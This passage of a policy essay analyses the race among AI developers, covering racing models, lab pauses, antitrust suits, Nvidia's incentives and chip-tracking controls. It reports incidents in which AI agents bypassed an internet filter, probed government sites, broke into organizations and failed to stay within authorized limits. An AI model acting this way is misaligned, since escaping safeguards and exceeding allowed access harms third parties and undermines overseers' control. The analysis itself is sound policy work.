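| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Either way, A gets one point more by racing, and the same is true for B. Both companies have agency in Huang's sense, and each uses it to race. They therefore get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

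If a company that races must expect to pay *L* in damages, racing brings it 4 − *L* when its rival holds back and 1 − *L* when its rival races. Holding back brings 3 and 0 in the same two cases. If *L* is greater than 1, holding back is better whatever the rival does, and neither company needs an agreement, a waiver or a new law.

Huang's position amounts to saying that *L* is already above 1, and the laboratories' position implies that it is below 1. Neither side has published an estimate. Much depends on how large the prize is. If one point is worth $10 billion, a 5% chance of losing a $20 billion lawsuit adds only $1 billion to the expected cost of racing, which is far too little. Even the certainty of paying $1.5 billion, as Anthropic did in the copyright case, would not change the decision. If a point is worth $1 billion, that payment would be enough. (A company also can't pay more than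 it owns, so *L* has a ceiling however large the harm.)

Liability works in the example because only a company that races has to pay it. A disaster that hurts everyone has a different effect. Suppose that any race, by one company or both, costs each of them 2 in expected harm:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

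A now prefers to hold back if B does, and to race if B races. Raising the shared harm from 2 to 2,000 would not stop A from racing if B races, because the harm would then happen whatever A did. A would lose 2,000 by holding back and 1,999 by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a more elaborate model and reaches a bleaker result, that rivals race as if there were no danger, however large the shared catastrophe.

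This assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If each racer adds to it, the prospect of a large enough disaster deters both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also challenges the numbers, arguing that racing raises the risks, that its prize may be smaller than it looks, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If that is right, the 4 in the first table should be less than 3, and the dilemma disappears.

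The remedy depends on which table is closer to the truth. In the first, A would race even if it knew that B was holding back, so only a penalty helps. In the second, A mainly needs proof that B is holding back, which outside evaluators might provide. The laboratories say publicly that they would slow down if the others did, which fits the second table better. But a company in the first table would also have good reason to say this.

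Both tables also treat the race as a single decision, but developers release new models every few months. Suppose each company holds back until the other races, and then races for good. A company that breaks the truce gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. Keeping the truce is at least as good as breaking it if the chance of another round is at least one in three. This result is encouraging for Huang because it doesn't require a government. But each company has to be able to see what the other is doing, and there has to be a next round. If recursive self-improvement lets one company pull permanently ahead, the round in which that happens is the last, and the threat of later retaliation no longer deters anyone.

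### How much safety a lead can buy

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which companies can choose any level of caution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model's main parts. Each company has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could build a transformative AI if it took no precautions. It also chooses its chance of avoiding disaster, a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the company down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The company with the highest score wins, but a disaster leaves every company with nothing.

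Suppose A has a capability of 0.8 and B has 0.5, both know this, and each cares only about winning. B can score 0.5 by taking no precautions. To stay ahead, A can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If their capabilities were equal, neither could take any precautions without letting the other pull ahead.

The leader can be safer when its rival minds losing less. Armstrong and his colleagues call how much a company minds a rival's safe victory *enmity*, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If enmity is *e* and the leader's advantage in capability is Δ, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If B would get half the value of winning from a safe victory by A, then *e* is 0.5, and A can raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. B would then have to cut its own safety level to 0.3 to overtake A, and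 a 30% chance of the full value of winning is worth no more to B than a 60% chance of half that value.

The number of companies matters too. The next table shows results for randomly drawn capabilities and maximum enmity. In the middle column, skipping every precaution gains a company as much speed as the largest possible difference in capability, and in the right-hand column a tenth as much.

| Companies in the race | Chance of disaster if caution costs a lot of speed | Chance of disaster if caution costs little speed |
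|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 10% |
| 5 | 83% | 22% |

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger grows as companies learn more about one another's capabilities. A company that doesn't know how close its rival is has less reason to cut its precautions to the minimum. AI companies publish test scores at every release, which helps rivals judge how close they are. The finding suggests that embedded evaluators should report on a company's precautions without telling its rivals how far ahead it is.

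These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that companies race once, the winner takes everything, precautions always slow a company down, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. In today's market, by contrast, several developers sell competing models at the same time. Some precautions, such as properly sealing a test network, also barely slow a developer down. Il Foglio reasonably asks whether the world needs an agreement on the pace of technology to stop agents from escaping a badly configured test. If the Hugging Face breach were the only concern, it wouldn't. The model better describes Amodei's other concern, that companies will automate their research before they understand the results, because caution there does slow companies down and the winner could end up far ahead.

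Amodei's third step applies the same reasoning to countries, but its two aims may conflict. He wants the United States to slow down and also to keep its lead over China through controls on chip exports. In Armstrong's model these aims are compatible, because a larger lead leaves more room for safety. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which they are less compatible. In that model, a laggard sprinting to catch up with a paused leader stops only if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply doesn't increase that fear. Amodei also proposes a step-by-step series of agreements with China, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and cites Cold War arms talks as a precedent. Such a limit would be harder to verify than a cap on missiles, which satellites could count,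 because a data center looks the same from the outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions.

### When companies did hold back

The record of 2026 offers some evidence on whether companies can stop by themselves.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026). The cost of these delays is not public, but OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter that included the pause.

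The second pause was broader. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past the filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI ended that run. Within days it paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. It set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

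Then OpenAI gave up the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This may have been the most expensive of OpenAI's decisions. If the unsourced report that its sales stayed at an annual pace of about $50 billion from September through November is right, the missing model could be part of the reason. But Huang could fairly cite this case in support of his side, because customers would complain about an agent that ignores its limits, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons not to sell it.

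After its models broke into three organizations, Anthropic stopped its outside tests of hacking skills and, for several weeks, paused the kinds of reinforcement learning it considered riskier, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Stopping the tests probably cost little in sales, but it left Anthropic knowing less about how dangerous its models' hacking skills were.

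On November 30, Anthropic announced a training delay of at least six weeks. The delay followed no particular accident, so it looks more like the pacing that Amodei had asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented it as one of several voluntary steps meant to show that Anthropic believed in the legislation he was proposing, which would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The delay therefore had a political purpose as well as a technical one. Amodei did not estimate its cost, but claimed that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

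He mentions some of these choices in his reply to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had criticized the company, including delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, but he thinks other considerations had compelled the company to make several of them.

Zuckerberg says the safety work that delayed Meta's Muse model took several months, which is longer than OpenAI's August pause and probably longer than Anthropic's six weeks. He nevertheless rejects an industry-wide slowdown. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a late model costs it less than it would cost a company that depends on selling models.

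These cases refute the strongest version of the laboratories' argument, that no company can ever stop alone. Three companies did, and none appears to have lost its place in the industry. But most of the stops whose length is known lasted weeks, and most dealt with a fault the company had already found in its own systems. Amodei wants a year or two to look for faults that nobody has found yet. In the race model, a company can be only as cautious as its lead allows, and a lead long enough for a six-week delay may not be long enough for a year-long one.

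Amodei himself describes a "race to the top" that works against the dilemma. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually become interested in the practice. If this effect is strong enough, it raises the reward for holding back from 3 in the first table to above 4. He also admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

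### Promises that depend on rivals

Company policies offer better support for the laboratories' case, because they show what developers will commit to in advance. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that promise in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

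Competition prompted the change, as Semafor's headline suggests. The new condition closely resembles the result of the race model, in which only a company with a lead can be cautious. Dropping the promise spared Anthropic a possibly enormous expense, but it also lost the company some trust, and Calvin put the change on his list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. He also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker set of rules with no binding provisions on models that it uses only internally. This gap is serious because OpenAI's agents did their damage before any release.

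OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has contained a similar condition since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause does not alter any requirement until OpenAI uses it, and it may change, since OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules.

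A conditional promise can work. In the repeated version of the two-company example, "I will hold back for as long as you do" is the strategy that keeps both companies from racing. But it requires a clear first commitment to hold back, and each company must be able to check that the other is keeping it. Anthropic's condition concerns the size of its lead, which outsiders can't easily measure. OpenAI's clause has a further problem, because one careless company can lead a careful one to loosen its rules. Both policies conflict with Huang's picture of companies that simply decline to ship what isn't ready, because both make the required level of safety depend partly on what another company has done.

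### The lawsuit against slowing down together

If companies will not hold back alone, they may have to agree to hold back together, but American law can restrict agreements between competitors. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, a possibility Anthropic had just raised.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, and asked to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies made an illegal deal on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. They say a slower pace makes their subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal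 deal* quotes their central argument, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous."

The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering endangers the public. The justices held that a group of competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided otherwise. That precedent is difficult for the laboratories if they made an agreement, but it is less clear that they did. Companies that act alike break the law only if they agreed to do so, and a public essay followed by a few approving posts is weak evidence of an agreement. Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption may help the plaintiffs. The pauses at OpenAI probably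 don't, since each followed an incident of its own.

The plaintiffs themselves appeal to safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled the safety rules through private agreements. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Existing antitrust doctrine also generally protects competitors who lobby the government together.

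Rowley's argument has some historical support. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on research, and they settled without a trial. A joint pace for AI could also become an agreement not to compete if the slowest company set it.

A shared standard could also give each company an excuse after an accident, but courts do not have to accept it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless, so following its custom is not a complete defense. A company that kept to an agreed pace and still caused harm could face the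 same argument, and Amodei's proposal would preserve that argument by leaving liability intact. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for the waiver itself a ruse.

The rulings in the case so far have been procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its part of the case into private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on October 27, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 16 in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

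By then, the same four companies and Meta were facing a suit for the opposite reason. On November 12, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop all five from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups accuse the companies of violating California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems. Such an order would be far harsher than anything Amodei has proposed. It would bind all five companies at once, so none would lose ground to the others by obeying it, although developers in China could continue.

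## The objection that Nvidia's sales make it a poor judge of safety

Slowing the developers down, whether by agreement, statute or court order, would probably reduce their spending on chips, which is why Huang's critics doubt his reassurances.

Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection in April 2026 in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He described Huang as "doubtless talking his agenda and book," meaning that Huang was promoting what he had a stake in. Mowshowitz disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, so he wasn't promoting his own financial interest by criticizing Huang. By his account, Huang makes self-serving arguments but has usually avoided factual claims that anyone could prove false.

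In September, Jo Ling Kent of CBS News asked Huang why Americans should trust him on AI safety, given his company's incentives. Senators of both parties raised a related objection at a public hearing on December 3. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, also warned against putting profit ahead of security. Both were discussing American chips that reach China, not AI that escapes its developers. The hearing is still relevant because Huang had also reassured the public about those chips, and some of the facts have since come out.

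### What Nvidia stands to lose

Nvidia depends almost entirely on data centers. Of the $390 billion it has promised its suppliers, it expects to pay $69 billion by late January 2027 and $203 billion in the following fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware. So about 70% of the total falls within the year or two of slowdown that Amodei thinks would help safety researchers. Nvidia is profitable enough that it would probably survive a slowdown, but it could end up with a large stock of unwanted memory chips.

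Nvidia also owns parts of the companies it supplies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* describes Nvidia as reinvesting its cash in cloud providers, suppliers and some of the biggest research laboratories. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's systems. In February 2026, Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI.

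These stakes complicate the objection. If a slowdown would protect the leading laboratories from newer competitors, as some of their critics claim, then Nvidia would gain from it as a shareholder. Huang opposes it anyway, so either he believes what he says or the chip sales matter more to him than the stakes. (One quarter of data-center sales is worth more than twice those two investments together, so the second explanation isn't far-fetched.)

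Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models that anyone can download, for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported in September. secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's November filing lists only an agreement to acquire the company, although Tom's Hardware wrote in September that Nvidia already owned it. Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models for free, partly because people who run them need chips. Nvidia could therefore lose business as a developer, as the owner of the platform and as a hardware vendor if a law restricted openly published models.

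Nvidia now earns less from China than the publicity suggests. In its latest quarter, the company made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips, about 2% of its revenue, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it is allowed to ship there, and has told investors not to expect revenue from China. Its stake there is mostly a large market that American law keeps it out of. Huang told CBS that every chip company should "serve the world, compete for the world."

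### Which harms would reach Nvidia

Huang replied to Kent that Nvidia's success is "directly connected to the safe deployment of products and services," and that the company's value would fall if deployment were unsafe.

This answer has more merit than his critics allow. A developer that cuts corners may take customers from a rival, so it can gain from racing even if racing damages the industry. Nvidia supplies nearly all developers, so it gains little when one overtakes another, and it loses if the public turns against AI as a whole. In the two-company example, Nvidia is a bit like an owner of both companies, who would rather have 3 from each than 1 from each.

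The comparison fails because an owner receives the companies' profits, while Nvidia receives part of what they spend. Companies that race each other buy more chips, even if the race leaves them poorer. OpenAI's latest quarterly loss was larger than its revenue, and much of its spending on computing went, directly or indirectly, to Nvidia and its competitors.

Some kinds of harm would also reach Nvidia much faster than others:

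| Harm | Who suffers first | Likely effect on Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|
| A chip calculates wrongly | Nvidia's customers | Refunds and lost orders |
| An agent deletes its users' files | The developer's customers | Small, unless they give up on AI instead of switching developers |
| An agent breaks into another company | That company | Small, unless governments react |
| Criminals use AI for hacking | Their victims | Possibly positive, since defenders buy AI too |
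| An accident leads governments to halt training | The public | Severe |

The autumn of 2026 offers a rough test of the third row. Four developers had admitted to break-ins by their models, yet Nvidia's revenue rose 20% in the quarter that ended in October, and secwatch.observer reports that the company expected about $130 billion in the next one. There is no sign so far that these break-ins cost Nvidia anything, though two quarters are too short to settle much because customers order chips long in advance. Once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, the same breach would at least affect its own property.

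The last row best supports Huang, because a halt to training would hurt Nvidia more than almost any other company. But Nvidia can protect itself from a halt either by helping to prevent the accident or by persuading governments not to react so strongly. Persuasion is cheaper, and it benefits Nvidia even if the danger is real, at least until the accident happens. Huang's answer therefore implies that Nvidia has a reason to want AI to be safe and also a reason to say that it is safe when it isn't.

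### What an interest proves

None of this refutes Huang's arguments. When he says that engineers can seal a test network, other engineers can examine the claim, and his interest in selling chips doesn't make it any less sound. A speaker's interest matters when listeners can't check the claim themselves. They should then give the speaker's word less weight, and they can calculate how much less if they are willing to guess at the speaker's habits.

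Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe, and then hears an expert call it safe. The expert knows the truth and always says "safe" when the system is safe. How much the statement should reassure the listener depends on how often the expert would also say "safe" about an unsafe system.

Of 1,000 such systems, 800 are safe and 200 are not. An expert who calls all the safe systems safe, but also 90% of the unsafe ones, says "safe" 980 times and is wrong 180 times. Hearing "safe" from this expert lowers the listener's estimate of the danger only from 20% to 18%. If the expert calls only 10% of the unsafe systems safe, they say "safe" 820 times and are wrong 20 times, so the estimate falls to 2.4%. In general, if the starting estimate is *p* and the expert calls unsafe systems safe at a rate *q*, the estimate after hearing "safe" is *pq*/(1 − *p* + *pq*).

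The same two experts are equally believable when they call a system unsafe, because neither ever says that about a safe one. Real people do raise false alarms, but someone who loses money by raising an alarm seldom does so without a good reason. Nvidia's reassurances therefore deserve much less weight than a warning from Nvidia would.

*q* reflects honest mistakes as well as lies, because an honest expert who never looked for the fault also calls unsafe systems safe. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang told senators he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics." Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after questioning Nvidia's general counsel that the company probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker. If so, Nvidia may have known little about smuggling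 because it had built little that could detect it. A company has less reason to look for a problem when finding it would reduce sales, and a listener who relies on its word is as misinformed as if it had lied.

### How earlier reassurances turned out

Huang's statements about chip smuggling give some idea of Nvidia's *q*. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China, as Insider.gr's *Nvidia* reports from a Bloomberg interview. He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, too much to carry off in a backpack. In December 2026 he conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. His first statement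 may have been an honest report of what he knew, but it still left the public with the wrong impression.

A second case concerns whether chips can report their location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed a bill that would require this and called the tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On November 30 it announced that it would require some customers to use its own location-checking software.

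In July 2025, Huang offered a third reassurance, that Americans did not have to worry about China's military using U.S. chips. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'we don't have to worry'*, he reasoned that no army would build on technology that the other side could restrict at any time. Listeners can weigh this argument without trusting him. It is plausible for systems that need years of new chips and support, but weaker for a model that an army trains once on chips it already has.

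Three cases can't establish a rate, particularly when critics chose them. A fair estimate would have to count all of Huang's reassurances, including any that came true. But these cases make the 90% figure look less like slander than it might have in 2025.

### Talk that costs nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied how much an expert with a stake in a decision can communicate to the person making it. In the simplest version of their model, an expert knows how dangerous something is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants the strictness of the rules to match the danger. The expert wants the rules to be weaker than that by a fixed amount, and both know this. The expert can say anything without penalty, so economists call such statements *cheap talk*.

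If the expert wants rules that are weaker by 0.1, exact reports are useless. If the danger were 0.5, the expert would claim 0.4, the regulator would correct for that, and the expert would then claim still less. The expert can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If the expert says "below," the regulator sets the rules at 0.35, the middle of that range, and if the expert says "above," at 0.85. When the danger is exactly 0.7, the expert wants rules of 0.6, which is equally far from both. The expert prefers 0.85 when the danger is higher and 0.35 when it is lower, and so has no reason to lie. If the expert wants rules that are weaker by more than 0.25, no statement conveys anything, so the regulator does best to ignore them all.

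So an expert with a moderate interest can still credibly say "this is very dangerous" or "this is not," but can't credibly make finer distinctions. Nobody knows how large Nvidia's bias is on this scale. Under this model, it also matters where Huang speaks, because lying to Congress is a crime. He made his admission about smuggling in a hearing, not in a television interview.

### Huang's statements, weighed one by one

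Huang told CBS that there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He called the predictions unscientific, but that doesn't show that the chance is zero, so listeners have to rely on his word for the figure. If a listener puts the chance at 1%, and thinks that the head of Nvidia would say "0%" in 90% of the cases where disaster was coming and in all the cases where it wasn't, hearing him say it should lower the estimate only to about 0.9%. Even this small change assumes that Huang would know whether disaster was coming. Nvidia does not train the leading models, and its chief executive probably sees less of their misbehavior than the laboratories' staff do.

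Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts the number with his earlier and more careful remarks. Weeks before, Huang had declined to call fear of AI a hoax, and had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina also notes that laboratories publish risk estimates and capability thresholds instead of claiming certainty. Nvidia has done something similar for the models it builds itself. Its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025) scores a model by its capabilities, its intended use and its degree of autonomy, and prescribes stricter checks for higher scores. A company that believed the risk to be zero would hardly need the scale. (In fairness, Huang was answering a question about the end of the world on television, and may have meant only "no.")

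His support for outside auditors deserves more credit, since audits could find problems that delay his customers' models. But the developers would bear most of the trouble, and audits don't by themselves reduce the number of chips anyone buys. Closing the laboratories would cost Nvidia a large part of its business, but his remark that "we have to shut the labs down" applies only to a laboratory that admits it cannot contain its experiments. If there is a 1% chance that any laboratory ever admits this, the expected cost to Nvidia is about 1% of what it would lose if the laboratories closed.

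The forecast that computing for evaluation could grow tenfold fits Nvidia's interest best of all. If a laboratory spends 5% of its computing on evaluation and multiplies that by ten without cutting anything else, it needs 45% more chips. A laboratory could instead move computing from training to evaluation, which would make it more careful without requiring more chips. Huang expects laboratories to reverse the balance between capability work and verification, so he may accept this too. The forecast could be right despite Nvidia's interest in it. Asking laboratories how much computing their evaluations use and how much they lack would test it better than pointing to Nvidia's sales.

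The safety measures he favors, which are better monitoring, simulated attacks and more evaluation, all need computing. In October he told Bloomberg that AI should monitor AI, "so we should accelerate AI technology," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. In September he told the Scottish summit to put safety first and also projected that chip sales would double, as Betz reports. He opposes slowdowns and export bans, which reduce sales. An engineer with no Nvidia shares might hold the same opinions, but they are also the opinions we would expect from someone who profits from Nvidia's sales.

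Actions that cost money are better evidence than statements. Nvidia is giving British universities $250 million worth of computing time over five years for research on AI safeguards. The gift is large for the researchers but equals only about five hours of Nvidia's revenue. But Republican senator Jim Banks said at the hearing that Nvidia had also spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese companies could. Eastland reports that Nvidia led the effort to remove the act from the defense bill in 2025. When Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies, Banks asked why he had fought a bill with that aim. Huang replied that he did not know its details.

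### Refusing to sell

A hardware vendor has some power over developers, however reliable its safety claims are, because it can choose its customers. When Bloomberg asked Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer, he said, "It's a hypothetical, but yes." The Straits Times reports that he would talk to the company first, and that he saw a limit to how far Nvidia should judge what customers do with its chips.

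Nvidia has used this power for other reasons. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, put a Singapore customer called Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia was obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. Huang was badly placed to judge Megaspeed because he had a relationship with one of its executives, which he did not report to Nvidia's board.

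In theory, a common supplier could get the laboratories to hold back without any agreement among them, by requiring the same precautions from each as a condition of sale. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), American law has generally let sellers choose their customers, though it gives less freedom to a seller trying to keep a monopoly.

Nvidia would have trouble withholding chips over safety. It would have to threaten the cloud companies that provide its chips to developers, and the largest of them supply more than half its revenue. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel told Huang in 2026 that two of the three best models, Claude and Gemini, had arguably been trained on Google's chips (Patel, in *Jensen Huang*). Cutting off Google would mostly push it further toward its own hardware. It would also hurt one of Nvidia's competitors, so few people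 would believe safety was the reason.

Nvidia also sees little of what happens further down the supply chain. Huang told the Senate that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer." Nvidia can't always tell which country its chips are in, so it is unlikely to know whether someone is training a dangerous model on them.

### Location checks and shut-off switches

A vendor also decides which controls its chips carry. The controls now under discussion came out of the dispute over China, but an agreement to slow AI development would need some of them too.

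On November 30, three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require the use of its tool, Fleet Intelligence, by *neoclouds* outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Customers install a program that sends Nvidia read-only data about each chip. The system estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

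A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because a signal in optical fiber covers only about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,000 kilometers each way, so the chip cannot be in Hong Kong, some 2,600 kilometers away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it cannot make it seem nearer. Someone could cheat by leaving another device in Singapore to answer for the missing chip. To make that harder, chips of the two newest generations also prove their identity cryptographically, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains.

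The system covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of those Nvidia has sold. Even at $100,000 per chip, its data-center sales in the latest quarter alone would amount to more than a million chips. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse them, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

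Congress may soon take part of the decision out of Nvidia's hands. Three bills are moving with the annual defense bill:

- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.
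- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. The White House added provisions on this, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).
- The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment to China, and would not directly limit Nvidia's sales.

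On December 3, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bills, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). A day later, Eastland reported that Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed to include all three bills in the final defense package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, so the odds now look better than 65%.

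A location check shows the government where a chip is, but not what it is computing. It could help verify a slowdown by showing how many chips a data center holds, but inspectors would still have to find out whether those chips were training a new model.

A remote shut-off would go further, and Nvidia rejects it. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a built-in switch would give hackers and hostile states a single weak point to attack. The argument suits Nvidia's business, because foreign customers don't want chips that the US government can turn off, and Chinese regulators had questioned the company about suspected backdoors only days earlier. It is also a good argument, because someone who stole the means to disable much of the world's AI hardware could do enormous damage. And data center operators can already switch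 their machines off, so a remote switch would matter mainly when an operator refused or had lost control.

### Who would do the judging

Huang doesn't claim that Nvidia should decide which AI is safe. He told Bloomberg that "we don't run other people's companies," and Nvidia says it trusts Congress and the administration to set export limits. The best-known plan for governing AI through its hardware also gives vendors a smaller role. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that chips are a practical point of control because they are countable, hard to make and come from very few suppliers. Governments would use that control to see who is training large models and to enforce rules, while vendors would supply records and build in the necessary features.

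That division of labor avoids asking Nvidia to judge its own customers, but it works only if the government is independent of Nvidia. Shepardson and colleagues report that Trump told CNBC he had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that Trump's financial disclosures show millions of dollars in Nvidia stock, and that Nvidia gave $25 million toward his White House ballroom a couple of months before his administration allowed H200 sales to China. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. The timing of the gift doesn't prove a deal, but anyone who discounts Huang's word because of Nvidia's sales has some reason to discount this administration's word about Nvidia too.

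## The charge that AI laboratories' warnings are sales talk

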